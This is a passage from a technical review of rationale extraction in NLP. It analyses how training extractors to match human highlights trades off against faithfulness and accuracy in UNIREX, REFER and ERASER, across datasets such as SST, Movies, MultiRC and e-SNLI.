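Joint training can change the task model, so highlights that explain an ordinary classifier badly might still explain one trained to use them. Chan and colleagues tested this on SST by training only the task model, using the task and faithfulness losses, and taking the word scores from a source with no trainable parameters. The table gives means over three random seeds, and the number after ± is presumably the standard deviation.

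| Source of word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.171 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.050 | 94.05% |
| Human highlights | 0.232 ± 0.088 | 0.249 ± 0.021 | 93.81% |
| Inverted highlights | 0.242 ± 0.010 | 0.357 ± 0.019 | 93.47% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.171 ± 0.038 | 92.97% |

On comprehensiveness, human highlights are 0.061 above random scores and 0.060 below integrated gradients. Both gaps are smaller than the 0.088 spread between runs with the highlights, so three seeds are too few to establish the order. The sufficiency results are clearer, with human highlights beating inverted ones by 0.108, about five times either spread. The words people marked therefore do convey the sentiment better than the rest. Integrated gradients beat the highlights by 0.078, about twice the larger spread,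 which is weaker evidence of a real difference.

Integrated gradients have an advantage over human highlights here because their scores come from the task model and change as it trains. The scores and the model can therefore adapt to each other, while the highlights stay fixed.

The highlights are also at a disadvantage in this test because they mark words without ranking them. On SST, they cover about 35 percent of the words. When the test selects the top 1, 5, 10 or 20 percent, it must choose arbitrarily among the marked words, and at 50 percent it must add unmarked ones. This may be why the two-network version of UNIREX, whose extractor learns to imitate the same highlights but gives graded scores, did better than the highlights themselves (0.319 versus 0.167). The test probably understates how faithful SST highlights could be.

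The task model's training also raises the scores of poor rationales. Integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.119 on a classifier trained without faithfulness losses. Rationales made from random scores reached 0.171 once the task model had trained to depend on them. Comprehensiveness scores from joint training are therefore not comparable with those from explanations applied after training.

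### Where highlights and predictions part ways

Annotators often leave redundant evidence out of their highlights, which lowers comprehensiveness. Suppose they had marked only "superb" and "moving" in the film review, and not "warm" or "funny". An extractor could raise comprehensiveness by also marking "warm", but the plausibility loss would penalize it. Comprehensiveness would also rise if the task model learned to ignore "warm" and "funny", but the model would then be a worse classifier.

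To see which datasets have redundant highlights, Carton and colleagues removed random words from the highlights, a few more at a time, and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If sufficiency holds while comprehensiveness falls quickly, any one of several words would have been enough for the prediction. They found this pattern on Movies, SST and the personal attacks dataset. On MultiRC and e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which indicates that the words work only in combination. So leaving out evidence should reduce comprehensiveness most on the sentiment datasets, and sufficiency most on comparison tasks like MultiRC and e-SNLI.

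This isn't a reliable rule, however. Annotators did not have to mark all the evidence in Movies, yet its highlights had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six datasets for RoBERTa. In Movies and MultiRC, comprehensiveness was also higher for the negative class than for the positive, even after normalization.

Marking whole sentences causes a different problem. Every word in a highlighted sentence has the same mark, so the extractor can't learn from the highlights which words to rank first. The top 5 percent of an average MultiRC passage is about 15 tokens, usually less than one highlighted sentence. An extractor that scores every word in the sentence equally gets perfect agreement scores but may include articles and prepositions in these short rationales. Whole sentences do stay grammatical when the rest of the passage is removed.

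Annotator disagreement mostly adds noise. If half the annotators would mark "acting" in the film review, the plausibility loss is lowest when the extractor gives the word a probability of 0.5. Such disagreement limits the agreement score, but it needn't push the extractor away from the words the task model uses. Consistent annotation patterns, such as those created by e-SNLI's rule against marking the premise of a neutral pair, do more damage.

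Annotators marked evidence for the correct label, so their highlights don't match the model's prediction when the model is wrong. This affects 6 percent of texts for an SST model with 94 percent accuracy, but nearly a third of MultiRC for BERT. Each error may do less harm on MultiRC, because the same sentences usually show whether an answer is true or false, whereas the words that support "positive" in a film review are poor evidence for "negative".

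### Adapting the supervision

Highlights can also help the task model predict labels, though some highlighted words help more than others. In a 2021 paper, Carton and colleagues removed words from MultiRC highlights and gave BERT only the words that remained. BERT was more accurate with these than with the full text until about 40 percent of the highlighted words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less. On FEVER and e-SNLI, even complete highlights gave BERT lower accuracy than the full text. Among only the texts that BERT labelled correctly from the complete highlights, accuracy fell below the full-text level once about 10 percent of the highlighted words were removed on FEVER, and 3 or 4 percent on e-SNLI.

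Some human highlights mislead the model. Given only the highlights, BERT mislabeled 26 percent of MultiRC texts. It had labeled 27 percent of those texts correctly when given the full text, so the highlights introduced errors on about 7 percent of the dataset. Overall accuracy still rose by about six points, so the highlights must have corrected roughly 13 percent of predictions.

The researchers then changed a select-then-predict model in four ways:

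- They gave mistakes on highlighted words 3 or 5 times the weight of mistakes on other words, so that the extractor would miss fewer of them.
- They averaged the extractor's raw scores over each sentence and selected whole sentences.
- They let the predictor see the full text, with a learned tag on each word showing whether the extractor had selected it.
- They dropped the plausibility loss for any text whose highlights led the predictor to the wrong label. They call this selective supervision.

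They trained 72 combinations each for MultiRC and FEVER, but only 36 for e-SNLI because selecting whole sentences makes no sense there. The table compares an ordinary BERT classifier, a select-then-predict model with unmodified highlight supervision, and the best combination.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary BERT | Accuracy, unmodified supervision | Accuracy, best combination | Token F1, unmodified supervision | Token F1, best combination |
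| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% | 0.465 | 0.571 |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% | 0.684 | 0.812 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 0.587 | 0.596 |

The gains over ordinary BERT are statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. Picking the best of so many models somewhat overstates the new methods' gains. A regression over all the combinations is less affected by this, and in it the extra weight on highlighted words has an estimated gain of 1.7 percentage points of accuracy on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. Sentence-level selection added 1.5 points on MultiRC and almost nothing on FEVER.

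All three winning models use the tags. This weakens their rationales, because a predictor that sees the full text can ignore the tags and use any word in it. Carton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and report no comprehensiveness scores for the extracted rationales. The tags weren't essential to the accuracy, since the best models without them reached 71.0 percent on MultiRC and 91.4 percent on FEVER. On e-SNLI, the best model without tags found every highlighted word but had a precision of only 0.20, so it must have selected nearly the whole text.

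Weighting highlighted words more heavily is less useful in a framework like UNIREX, which always selects a fixed share of the words. Let π be the probability that annotators would mark a given word. With a weight *w* on highlighted words, the plausibility loss is lowest when the extractor outputs

*q* = *w*π / (*w*π + 1 − π)

For *w* = 5, a word with π = 0.3 gets 0.68 and a word with π = 0.6 gets 0.88. Both values rise but their order doesn't change, so an extractor that fits the data well would select the same top 20 percent as before. The weight matters when the extractor keeps every word above a fixed threshold, because more words then exceed it.

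Selective supervision was the one change that failed. It lowered agreement even on the texts whose highlights were useful, with token F1 falling from 0.790 to 0.612 on FEVER and from 0.612 to 0.490 on e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues suggest a lack of training data, but that seems unlikely for e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training pairs. A likelier cause is that, once a text loses its plausibility loss, nothing in the objective penalizes the extractor for selecting too much. That would explain why the best e-SNLI model with selective supervision found 93 percent of the highlighted words, while only a third of the words it selected were highlighted. Anyone who drops misleading highlights should probably limit rationale length to make up for the missing loss.

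### How many texts need highlights

Highlights cost money, and most of the labelled texts in a new project won't have them. Chan and colleagues tested how few are enough by keeping the highlights for 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 100 percent of the training texts. SST has 6,920 training texts, so 0.5 percent is 35 of them.

If batches of 32 texts were drawn at random, about 85 percent of them would contain no highlighted texts. Chan and colleagues therefore fill half of each batch with highlighted texts and half with unhighlighted ones, for which they set the plausibility loss to zero. Each unhighlighted text appears once per epoch, which takes about 430 batches. The 35 highlighted texts fill 16 places in every batch, so each appears nearly 200 times per epoch.

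With these 35 texts, both versions of UNIREX reached an AUPRC of about 0.75. With highlights for every text, the two-network version reached 0.858 and the shared encoder 0.826. Random scores get 0.449 on SST, so for the two-network version, 35 texts gave nearly three quarters of the full set's improvement over random. An attribution method gained nothing from any number of highlights, because it has no parameters of its own to train.

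SST is probably an easy case because an algorithm produced its highlights by a consistent rule. But Chan and colleagues report a similar pattern on CoS-E, where people marked the highlights. It seems sensible to start by buying a few dozen carefully marked texts, plus a separate marked set for testing. The money saved by marking fewer texts could pay for marking all the evidence in each one, which would reduce the problem of redundant evidence.

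The oversampling may hurt accuracy or faithfulness, because the same batches also train the task model, so half of the examples in its task loss come from the same 35 reviews. Chan and colleagues plot only agreement (AUPRC) for this experiment, so anyone copying the method should track accuracy and faithfulness too, or compute the task loss on separate, ordinary batches.

### Whether agreement should be a training target

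Some researchers object to training for agreement, however good the highlights are. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that marks random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because they can spot errors from the odd-looking explanations, but none of the explanations reflects how the system works.

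The example also suggests a risk for joint training. An extractor trained on human highlights tends to mark sensible words even when the prediction is wrong, so users lose the warning that a strange rationale might have given.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the related objection that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. Highlights from people who never saw the model contain no information about how it works, so scoring an explanation by how well it matches them can penalize a correct explanation of a model that reasons strangely. The objection is right about an existing model, but it applies less to joint training, where the highlights help shape the model.

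The case for plausibility rests on what readers need. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists plausibility as a desirable property because it helps people accept and interpret an explanation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further, arguing that users may gain more from an explanation that fits their context than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm. Users in that study found technically correct explanations unintelligible. But one of its AI experts warned that a false explanation could be more fatal in medicine, and the paper acknowledges the risk of inaccurate explanations. Acceptance is also an awkward reason to train for plausibility, since people can accept an unfaithful explanation just as readily.

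*The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) reports that explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misled people about how the models would behave on other inputs, and it calls for methods that do more than optimize plausibility. Highlighted words are a different kind of explanation, but they can mislead readers in the same way. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls people's habit of reading human intentions into a model a double-edged sword, because it can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

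Resck and colleagues reply that the ethical concerns are smaller if explanations stay faithful to the model's decisions. They train the classifier to predict from highlighted words and leave the explanation method unchanged, because they don't want to teach the model to manipulate its explanations. They hope that if the explanations then look more sensible, it is because the model's reasoning has changed. Their argument holds only to the extent that the explanation method is faithful, which they acknowledge is an assumption.

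In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness alone is not enough, because people read human behaviour into highlighted words. A reader who sees "superb" and "warm" marked will assume the model judged the review by those words, as a person would. The standard they propose, which fits this approach, is that an explanation should be *aligned*, meaning that it is faithful and the model's decision process matches what people take the explanation to mean. Highlighting the words people would mark doesn't guarantee alignment.

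The objections are therefore strongest when a plausibility loss trains a separate extractor and nothing makes the task model depend on the words the extractor marks. They are weaker when faithfulness losses create that dependence, or when the highlights train the classifier directly. Even then, training for agreement makes agreement weaker evidence about the model. If an extractor that never learned from highlights marks sensible words, and its scores are faithful, that is some evidence that the model relies on sensible words. If the extractor was trained on highlights, the same agreement may show only that it learned to imitate annotators, so the evidence about the model has to come from the deletion tests and other experiments.

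## Measuring what agreement with human highlights costs

The cleanest way to measure how much training for agreement with human highlights reduces accuracy and faithfulness is to train the same task model and extractor four times on the same data, changing only the losses. The first run uses the task loss alone, the second adds the faithfulness losses (comprehensiveness and sufficiency), the third adds the plausibility loss instead, and the fourth uses all of these losses.

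The effect of training for agreement with human highlights is the change in scores between the run with only the faithfulness losses and the run that adds the plausibility loss. If comprehensiveness falls from 0.40 to 0.30 between these runs, adding the plausibility loss lowered it by 0.10. The task-only run gives a baseline for judging the size of that drop. If comprehensiveness was 0.28 there, the faithfulness losses had raised it by 0.12, and adding the plausibility loss reversed most of that gain.

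Comparing the plausibility-only run with the run that trains for both plausibility and faithfulness measures what the faithfulness losses add to a model whose extractor already imitates highlights. It doesn't measure how much faithfulness is lost by training for agreement with highlights, because comprehensiveness could rise a lot between these two runs and still end far below the faithfulness-only run.

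Neither UNIREX nor REFER has all four runs on every dataset. "All five" below means SST, Movies, CoS-E, MultiRC and e-SNLI.

| Extractor | Task only | Faithfulness only | Plausibility only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNIREX, two networks | none | none | all five | all five |
| UNIREX, shared encoder | none | none | none | all five |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients | all five | all five | none | all five |
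| REFER | e-SNLI | e-SNLI, CoS-E | e-SNLI, CoS-E | e-SNLI, CoS-E |

The first row has gaps because only the plausibility loss trains the extractor in the two-network version of UNIREX. Without that loss, the extractor would keep picking arbitrary words, and the faithfulness losses would train the task model to depend on them. The result would probably resemble the SST run with random word scores, and training for agreement would appear to have no downside compared with such a weak baseline. A useful faithfulness-only run needs an extractor that can find the words the task model uses. Integrated gradients can do this to some extent, and so can REFER's extractor, which receives an estimated gradient from the faithfulness losses.

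### What the faithfulness losses add

The two-network model allows one clean comparison, between training with the plausibility loss alone (Chan and colleagues' DLM-P) and training with the plausibility and faithfulness losses together (DLM-FP). Each cell gives the result of the first run, then the second. The task score is accuracy in percent for SST and CoS-E, and macro F1 for the others.

| Dataset | Task score | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
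| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 94.9 → 93.8 | 0.844 → 0.858 | 0.142 → 0.319 | 0.255 → 0.167 |
| Movies | 95.8 → 94.3 | 0.943 → 0.937 | 0.024 → 0.283 | 0.238 → 0.216 |
| CoS-E | 64.1 → 62.5 | 0.761 → 0.764 | 0.180 → 0.293 | 0.390 → 0.321 |
| MultiRC | 69.9 → 67.5 | 0.718 → 0.719 | 0.127 → 0.135 | 0.322 → 0.165 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 → 90.5 | 0.879 → 0.870 | 0.311 → 0.335 | 0.371 → 0.346 |

Adding the faithfulness losses lowers the task score by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both improve on every dataset, with comprehensiveness gains ranging from 0.008 on MultiRC to 0.259 on Movies.

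AUPRC changes by less than 0.015 on every dataset. The faithfulness losses never reach this extractor, so it learns to imitate highlights in both runs, and the small differences come from things like random seeds and the choice of weights and training epoch. The similar scores are therefore not evidence that faithfulness and agreement are compatible.

Only the task loss trains the task model in the plausibility-only run, so it too is an ordinary classifier. Chan and colleagues also trained a separate set of ordinary classifiers for their integrated-gradients baseline. On SST, the plausibility-only models average 94.86 percent and the baseline classifiers 93.81, so training on the same loss twice produced a gap of about one point. The model with all the losses also scored 93.81, so its apparent drop on SST could easily be noise. Compared with the baseline classifiers, it scored 1.0 point lower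 on Movies, 1.1 on CoS-E, 2.3 on MultiRC and 0.3 on e-SNLI. A real drop is most likely on MultiRC.

On Movies, the ordinary classifier has a comprehensiveness of only 0.024. Deleting the words people would highlight hardly changed its confidence, even at the longest setting, which removes half the review. This is less surprising given that a 774-token review usually contains its verdict several times. Joint training raised the average to 0.283, but with a spread of 0.217 over three seeds. Scores of 0.07, 0.28 and 0.50 would give almost exactly that mean and spread, so the faithfulness losses may have had very little effect in one of the three runs.

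MultiRC has the opposite pattern. Its sufficiency improved by 0.157, the most of any dataset, while comprehensiveness barely changed. The task model learned to answer from the selected words but stayed nearly as confident when they were removed.

### Faithfulness alone against both

UNIREX has only one baseline for measuring how much training for agreement worsens the other results, the faithfulness-only run with integrated gradients (AA-F). The table compares it with the two models trained on both faithfulness and agreement losses, one with two networks and one with a shared encoder (SLM-FP). The number after ± is presumably the standard deviation over three seeds.

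| Dataset | Score | Faithfulness only, integrated gradients | Both, two networks | Both, shared encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | Comprehensiveness | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.319 ± 0.090 | 0.302 ± 0.039 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.171 ± 0.038 | 0.167 ± 0.036 | 0.113 ± 0.013 |
| Movies | Comprehensiveness | 0.505 ± 0.134 | 0.283 ± 0.217 | 0.313 ± 0.059 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.122 ± 0.100 | 0.216 ± 0.005 | 0.213 ± 0.014 |
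| CoS-E | Comprehensiveness | 0.297 ± 0.141 | 0.293 ± 0.043 | 0.390 ± 0.087 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.286 ± 0.084 | 0.321 ± 0.070 | 0.424 ± 0.110 |
| MultiRC | Comprehensiveness | 0.505 ± 0.050 | 0.135 ± 0.072 | 0.198 ± 0.038 |
| | Sufficiency | −0.071 ± 0.020 | 0.165 ± 0.029 | 0.171 ± 0.027 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.330 ± 0.018 | 0.335 ± 0.018 | 0.353 ± 0.017 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.383 ± 0.055 | 0.346 ± 0.023 | 0.356 ± 0.015 |

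Agreement with human highlights is much higher after training for it. With two networks, AUPRC rises from 0.48 to 0.86 on SST, from 0.09 to 0.94 on Movies, from 0.47 to 0.76 on CoS-E, from 0.19 to 0.72 on MultiRC and from 0.45 to 0.87 on e-SNLI.

Training the two-network model to agree with human highlights barely affected its faithfulness on SST, CoS-E and e-SNLI. Comprehensiveness changed by less than 0.03, and sufficiency improved slightly on SST and e-SNLI and worsened slightly on CoS-E. Faithfulness dropped more on the other two datasets. On Movies, comprehensiveness fell by 0.222 and sufficiency worsened by 0.094, and on MultiRC they worsened by 0.370 and 0.236. The shared encoder's results were similar, except on CoS-E, where comprehensiveness improved but sufficiency clearly worsened.

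With only three seeds, a difference between two averages should be at least three or four times its standard error before one trusts it. That standard error is √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/3), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two spreads. For comprehensiveness on Movies, the standard error is 0.147, so the fall of 0.222 is only 1.5 times as large. On MultiRC, it is 0.051 and the fall is about seven times as large, while the change in sufficiency is more than eleven times its standard error. So for UNIREX, some measure clearly got worse on MultiRC, one may have got worse on Movies, and none visibly got worse on the other three datasets, though the spreads on CoS-E are wide enough to hide a moderate decline.

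### The extractor changes too

These comparisons have a serious confound. Moving from the faithfulness-only run to the two-network model adds the plausibility loss, but it also replaces integrated gradients with a trained network. Unlike integrated gradients, a network that learns only from highlights can't adapt as the task model trains, so it might be less faithful even if its highlights were good evidence.

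Comparing gains instead of levels accounts for the two extractors' different starting points. The faithfulness losses raised comprehensiveness by very similar amounts for integrated gradients and the two-network model on SST (0.173 and 0.177), CoS-E (0.081 and 0.113) and e-SNLI (0.022 and 0.024). Integrated gradients gained more on Movies (0.371 versus 0.259) and MultiRC (0.343 versus 0.008). The split between datasets therefore isn't caused by integrated gradients starting out with better words, though it could still be caused by their ability to adapt during training.

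Integrated gradients averages gradients at several points between a blank input and the real one, and Chan and colleagues used only three points to save computation. For ordinary SST classifiers, using 50 points raised comprehensiveness from 0.119 to 0.265 and improved sufficiency from 0.258 to 0.199, with no change to the classifier. A more careful attribution method might therefore have set a higher baseline, making the loss of faithfulness from agreement with human highlights look larger.

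The baseline of 0.505 on Movies and MultiRC is suspiciously high. Both tasks have two labels, so removing a model's evidence should lower its probability for the predicted label to about one half. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, an average fall of 0.505 leaves that label at 0.495 or less on average, even though the average includes texts missing only 1 percent of their tokens. The model probably switches to the opposite label on many texts when a few words are removed. The comprehensiveness loss rewards this switch until it reaches its margin. Part of what the two-network model "lost" on these datasets may be this trained switch, which few people would want from a classifier.

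In a smaller experiment on SST, Chan and colleagues kept the same extractor type, shared encoder and losses but enlarged the extractor's output layer, which lets it imitate highlights better.

| Extractor output layer | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.826 | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 2,048 units | 0.838 | 0.323 | 0.144 | 93.7% |
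| Three hidden layers of 4,096 units | 0.845 | 0.295 | 0.154 | 93.2% |

AUPRC rose by 0.020 and sufficiency worsened by 0.041, about 2.4 times the standard error. Comprehensiveness showed no trend. Chan and colleagues read this as a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness. Sufficiency does worsen at each step, but three seeds are too few to be sure. If the trade-off is real, it is small. In that case, the crudeness of the comparison with integrated gradients may partly explain why it showed no loss of faithfulness on this dataset.

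### Why Movies and MultiRC might differ

With five datasets, many properties could separate two from the other three. The explanations below are hypotheses, and none has had a proper test.

Text length is the best-fitting explanation, since Movies and MultiRC have by far the longest texts. A longer text has more words a model could rely on, so requiring it to use the highlighted ones rules out more alternatives. The score can also vary more in long texts, because the shortest rationales from an SST snippet contain at most one word and can't contribute much to the average.

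Chan and colleagues also ran their SST-trained models, without further training, on Yelp and Amazon reviews, which are usually much longer than SST snippets. The two-network model with both kinds of loss had *higher* comprehensiveness than the faithfulness-only model, 0.265 against 0.138 on Yelp and 0.232 against 0.130 on Amazon. Long texts at test time are evidently not enough to make training for agreement lower comprehensiveness. Length could still matter during training, when the task model and integrated gradients adapt to each other.

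Highlight granularity is another possible explanation. MultiRC's highlights cover whole sentences and don't rank the words within them, which would hurt the short rationales most. Chan and colleagues report only averages over the five rationale lengths, so readers can't check this from their tables. Granularity also explains the Movies results less well, because the highlights in Movies are shorter spans.

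Some evidence suggests that coarse units aren't bad in themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares highlights for T5, a text-generating Transformer, on e-SNLI. Interacting spans had a better sufficiency score than single tokens (1.003 against 4.848, where lower is better) and better comprehensiveness (4.819 against 3.809, where higher is better). These values exceed 1, so they can't be plain differences in probability and aren't comparable with the tables above. Even randomly chosen spans had better sufficiency (2.615) than the selected tokens. Keeping neighbouring words together seems to help a model process the remaining text, though the spans may have scored better simply because they contained more words.

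A third possibility is highlight density. Annotators marked a smaller share of the text in Movies and MultiRC than in the other datasets, so the highlights leave the model fewer words to depend on. But the share depends on how one counts, and Kamp and colleagues put it at 21 percent for e-SNLI, close to MultiRC's 17 percent.

Three other explanations can't account for the difference between the groups. The first is the amount of training data, because MultiRC has more training examples than SST or CoS-E, and Movies has fewer than either. The second is having only two labels, because SST also has two. The third is evidence missing from the highlights, because DeYoung and colleagues class the highlights of both MultiRC and CoS-E as comprehensive, meaning that annotators were supposed to mark all the evidence.

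Someone with the trained models could separate the effect of passage length from that of highlight granularity by comparing the fall in comprehensiveness on short and long MultiRC test passages. All of these passages have sentence-level highlights, so granularity alone could not explain a much larger fall on the longer ones.

### REFER's runs on e-SNLI and CoS-E

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini come closer to the four-run design, because REFER's extractor can learn from the faithfulness losses and so stays the same across the runs. They report full sets of scores for e-SNLI and CoS-E, but no spreads.

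| Dataset | Losses added to the task loss | Task score | AUPRC | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | None | 90.5 | 0.211 | 0.254 | 0.243 | 0.205 |
| | Faithfulness | 90.7 | 0.596 | 0.444 | 0.305 | 0.000 |
| | Plausibility | 87.8 | 0.841 | 0.791 | 0.313 | 0.177 |
| | Both | 91.1 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.309 | 0.040 |
| CoS-E | Faithfulness | 63.2 | 0.669 | 0.384 | 0.280 | 0.000 |
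| | Plausibility | 61.4 | 0.768 | 0.699 | 0.183 | 0.210 |
| | Both | 64.2 | 0.739 | 0.688 | 0.121 | 0.149 |

On e-SNLI, adding training on human highlights to the faithfulness losses left comprehensiveness unchanged, worsened sufficiency by 0.040, and raised token F1 from 0.444 to 0.813. Some loss of sufficiency is expected because the highlights leave out the premise of every neutral pair. The faithfulness losses alone, without any human highlights, raised the extractor's AUPRC against those highlights from 0.211 to 0.596. The words useful to the model on this dataset apparently overlap considerably with the words people mark.

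Faithfulness looks much worse on CoS-E. Adding the plausibility loss to the faithfulness losses cut comprehensiveness from 0.280 to 0.121 and raised sufficiency from zero to 0.149. If this result holds up, plausibility and faithfulness can conflict even on short texts like those in CoS-E. The result also differs from that in UNIREX, where the two-network model kept its comprehensiveness on CoS-E.

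The CoS-E figures are hard to interpret, though. The run with both kinds of loss has lower comprehensiveness than the run with plausibility alone (0.121 against 0.183), so adding a loss that rewards comprehensiveness seems to have reduced it. The sufficiency loss might have counteracted this loss, or the difference may be noise. In UNIREX, the spread of comprehensiveness on CoS-E was as high as 0.141 for one method. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also tuned the rationale length along with the loss weights, so the runs may differ in more than their losses.

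The e-SNLI results give some indication of the noise. Elsewhere in the paper, a REFER model also described as having both kinds of loss has a sufficiency of 0.059 instead of 0.040, a comprehensiveness of 0.329 instead of 0.309, and a macro F1 of 90.4 instead of 91.1. The difference of 0.019 in sufficiency between the two models is about half the worsening attributed to training for agreement.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report a sufficiency of 0.0000 for both faithfulness-only runs, which is also odd, because an average measured over thousands of texts should rarely be that close to zero. The REFER paper's introduction seems to describe a select-then-predict model, which scores zero by construction, but then the runs with both kinds of loss should also have scored zero, and they didn't. Setting every negative drop to zero could also produce the result if no text had a positive drop. Until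 someone reproduces these runs, it is safer to compare against the plausibility-only run. Adding the faithfulness losses to that run improved sufficiency from 0.177 to 0.040 on e-SNLI and from 0.210 to 0.149 on CoS-E.

REFER's plausibility-only run should score about the same as UNIREX's, because both pair an ordinary classifier with a separate network that imitates highlights, and both use BigBird-Base, a Transformer for long texts. Their comprehensiveness scores are nearly identical, at 0.313 and 0.311 on e-SNLI and 0.183 and 0.180 on CoS-E, but REFER's sufficiency scores are much lower, at 0.177 and 0.210 compared with UNIREX's 0.371 and 0.390. REFER's task scores are also about three points lower on both datasets. One explanation is that REFER's task model was in fact trained partly on selected words, which would make it better at reading fragments and worse at reading whole texts. The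 teams may also have computed sufficiency differently. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini copied UNIREX's scores into their tables as baselines and found it interesting that REFER stayed far more faithful than other methods even when trained only for plausibility. Nearly all of that advantage over UNIREX's plausibility-only run comes from the difference in sufficiency.

They ran two further experiments on the trade-off between agreement with human highlights and the other two goals. On CoS-E they tried nine combinations of loss weights and saw "a slight reverse correlation" between plausibility and faithfulness. They also varied the share of training texts with highlights from 0.1 to 100 percent. If training for agreement reduced faithfulness, more highlights should have meant less faithful rationales, but they found no clear relationship. Task performance fell as highlights increased, which is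 hard to reconcile with the table, where the runs with both kinds of loss have the best task scores.

Finally, they tested whether the gains hold on data the models hadn't seen. They ran the e-SNLI models trained with no added losses and with both kinds on MNLI, a broader collection of sentence pairs, and HANS, a set of pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shallow cues such as shared words. On MNLI, the added losses raised comprehensiveness from 0.212 to 0.310 and improved sufficiency from 0.206 to 0.109. On HANS, comprehensiveness rose from 0.272 to 0.320 and sufficiency improved from 0.305 to 0.071. Accuracy fell by about half a point on MNLI and one point on HANS. Joint training clearly improved faithfulness on the new data, but without a faithfulness-only run on these datasets, one can't tell what the highlights contributed.

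### Newer evidence

*ICE* (2026) describes a way of testing explanations of language models and examines whether explanations that match human highlights are also more faithful. For models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI, the correlation between agreement and faithfulness was below 0.04 in absolute value. This fits the small trade-off on e-SNLI in UNIREX and REFER, but *ICE* did not train the explanations to match human highlights. Training for agreement could still produce a large trade-off, even if the correlation is near zero without it.

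The same work gives reason for caution about all the e-SNLI figures above. For Llama-3.2, deleting words made the explanations look faithful, with a score of 86.4 percent. Filling the gaps with retrieved text lowered the score to 42.6 percent, which counts as worse than unfaithful. For Qwen, both methods gave about 77 percent.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) studies language models that learn a task from a few examples and mark their own evidence. Accuracy correlated strongly with agreement with human highlights, which is a reason not to expect agreement to reduce accuracy much. However, a model that understands a text better would do well on both without either causing the other.

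The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of dataset. Kamp and colleagues measured the sufficiency of human highlights for four small Transformers, each fine-tuned three times per task. BERT was generally less confident with the highlights alone than with the full text, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, was generally more confident. On e-SNLI, BERT differed widely from the other three. UNIREX and REFER both use BigBird-Base, so the trade-offs in their tables might be quite different with another model trained on the same texts.

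## What happens when the predictor sees only the selected words

In a full-input model, training for agreement with human highlights can worsen the deletion scores without changing the predicted labels. In a select-then-predict model, the harm shows up as lower accuracy instead. The predictor receives only "but acting superb warm moving" from the film review, so its output is the same for the full review as for those five words. If that output is 0.80, sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, and it stays at zero however badly the selector chooses. But if the selector learns to pick highlighted words that are poor evidence for the label, the predictor makes more mistakes.

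Comprehensiveness has no such guarantee, as Chan and colleagues point out. The selector left out "funny", so when the predictor sees only the other 20 words, it may predict "positive" again from that word alone. Comprehensiveness would then be close to zero. The label loss doesn't reward the selector for including a word the predictor can do without, and a limit on length favors dropping it.

A low score also means something different here. It shows that the text contains evidence the rationale leaves out, but the predictor can't have relied on that evidence because it never receives the leftover words in normal use. The missing evidence matters to a reader who wants all the reasons for calling the review positive, and much less to one who only wants to know what the predictor used.

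One remedy is to add a third network, an adversary, that tries to predict the label from the leftover words, and to reward the selector when the adversary fails. Mo Yu and colleagues proposed this in 2019. According to the 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, such an adversary restores the comprehensiveness that plain select-then-predict models lack. In the film review, the adversary would learn to use "funny", and the selector would learn to select that word. This could conflict with a highlight loss wherever annotators left redundant evidence unmarked.

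### ERASER's baselines with and without highlights

DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola with BERT and trained it in two ways. Without highlights, the loss is

label loss + penalties on long and scattered selections

When human highlights are available, the training loss also includes the cross-entropy between the selector's word probabilities and those highlights. The label loss trains the selector too, through reinforcement learning, so the selector has a joint objective whose goals can favor different words.

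Their other supervised baseline is a pipeline of two BERT models trained without a joint objective. The first learns from human highlights which text is evidence, and the second learns to predict labels from the highlighted text. At test time, the second model receives whatever text the first one selects, including any mistakes.

The table gives task scores (accuracy for CoS-E, macro F1 for the rest), with token F1 against human highlights in brackets. The full-input column is for the BERT model also used for the attribution baselines.

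| Dataset | Full input | Joint, no highlights | Joint, highlights | Pipeline, highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movies | 0.970 | 0.920 (0.322) | 0.914 (0.285) | 0.860 (0.145) |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.718 (0.000) | 0.719 (0.234) | 0.877 (0.812) |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.648 (0.000) | 0.655 (0.456) | 0.633 (0.412) |
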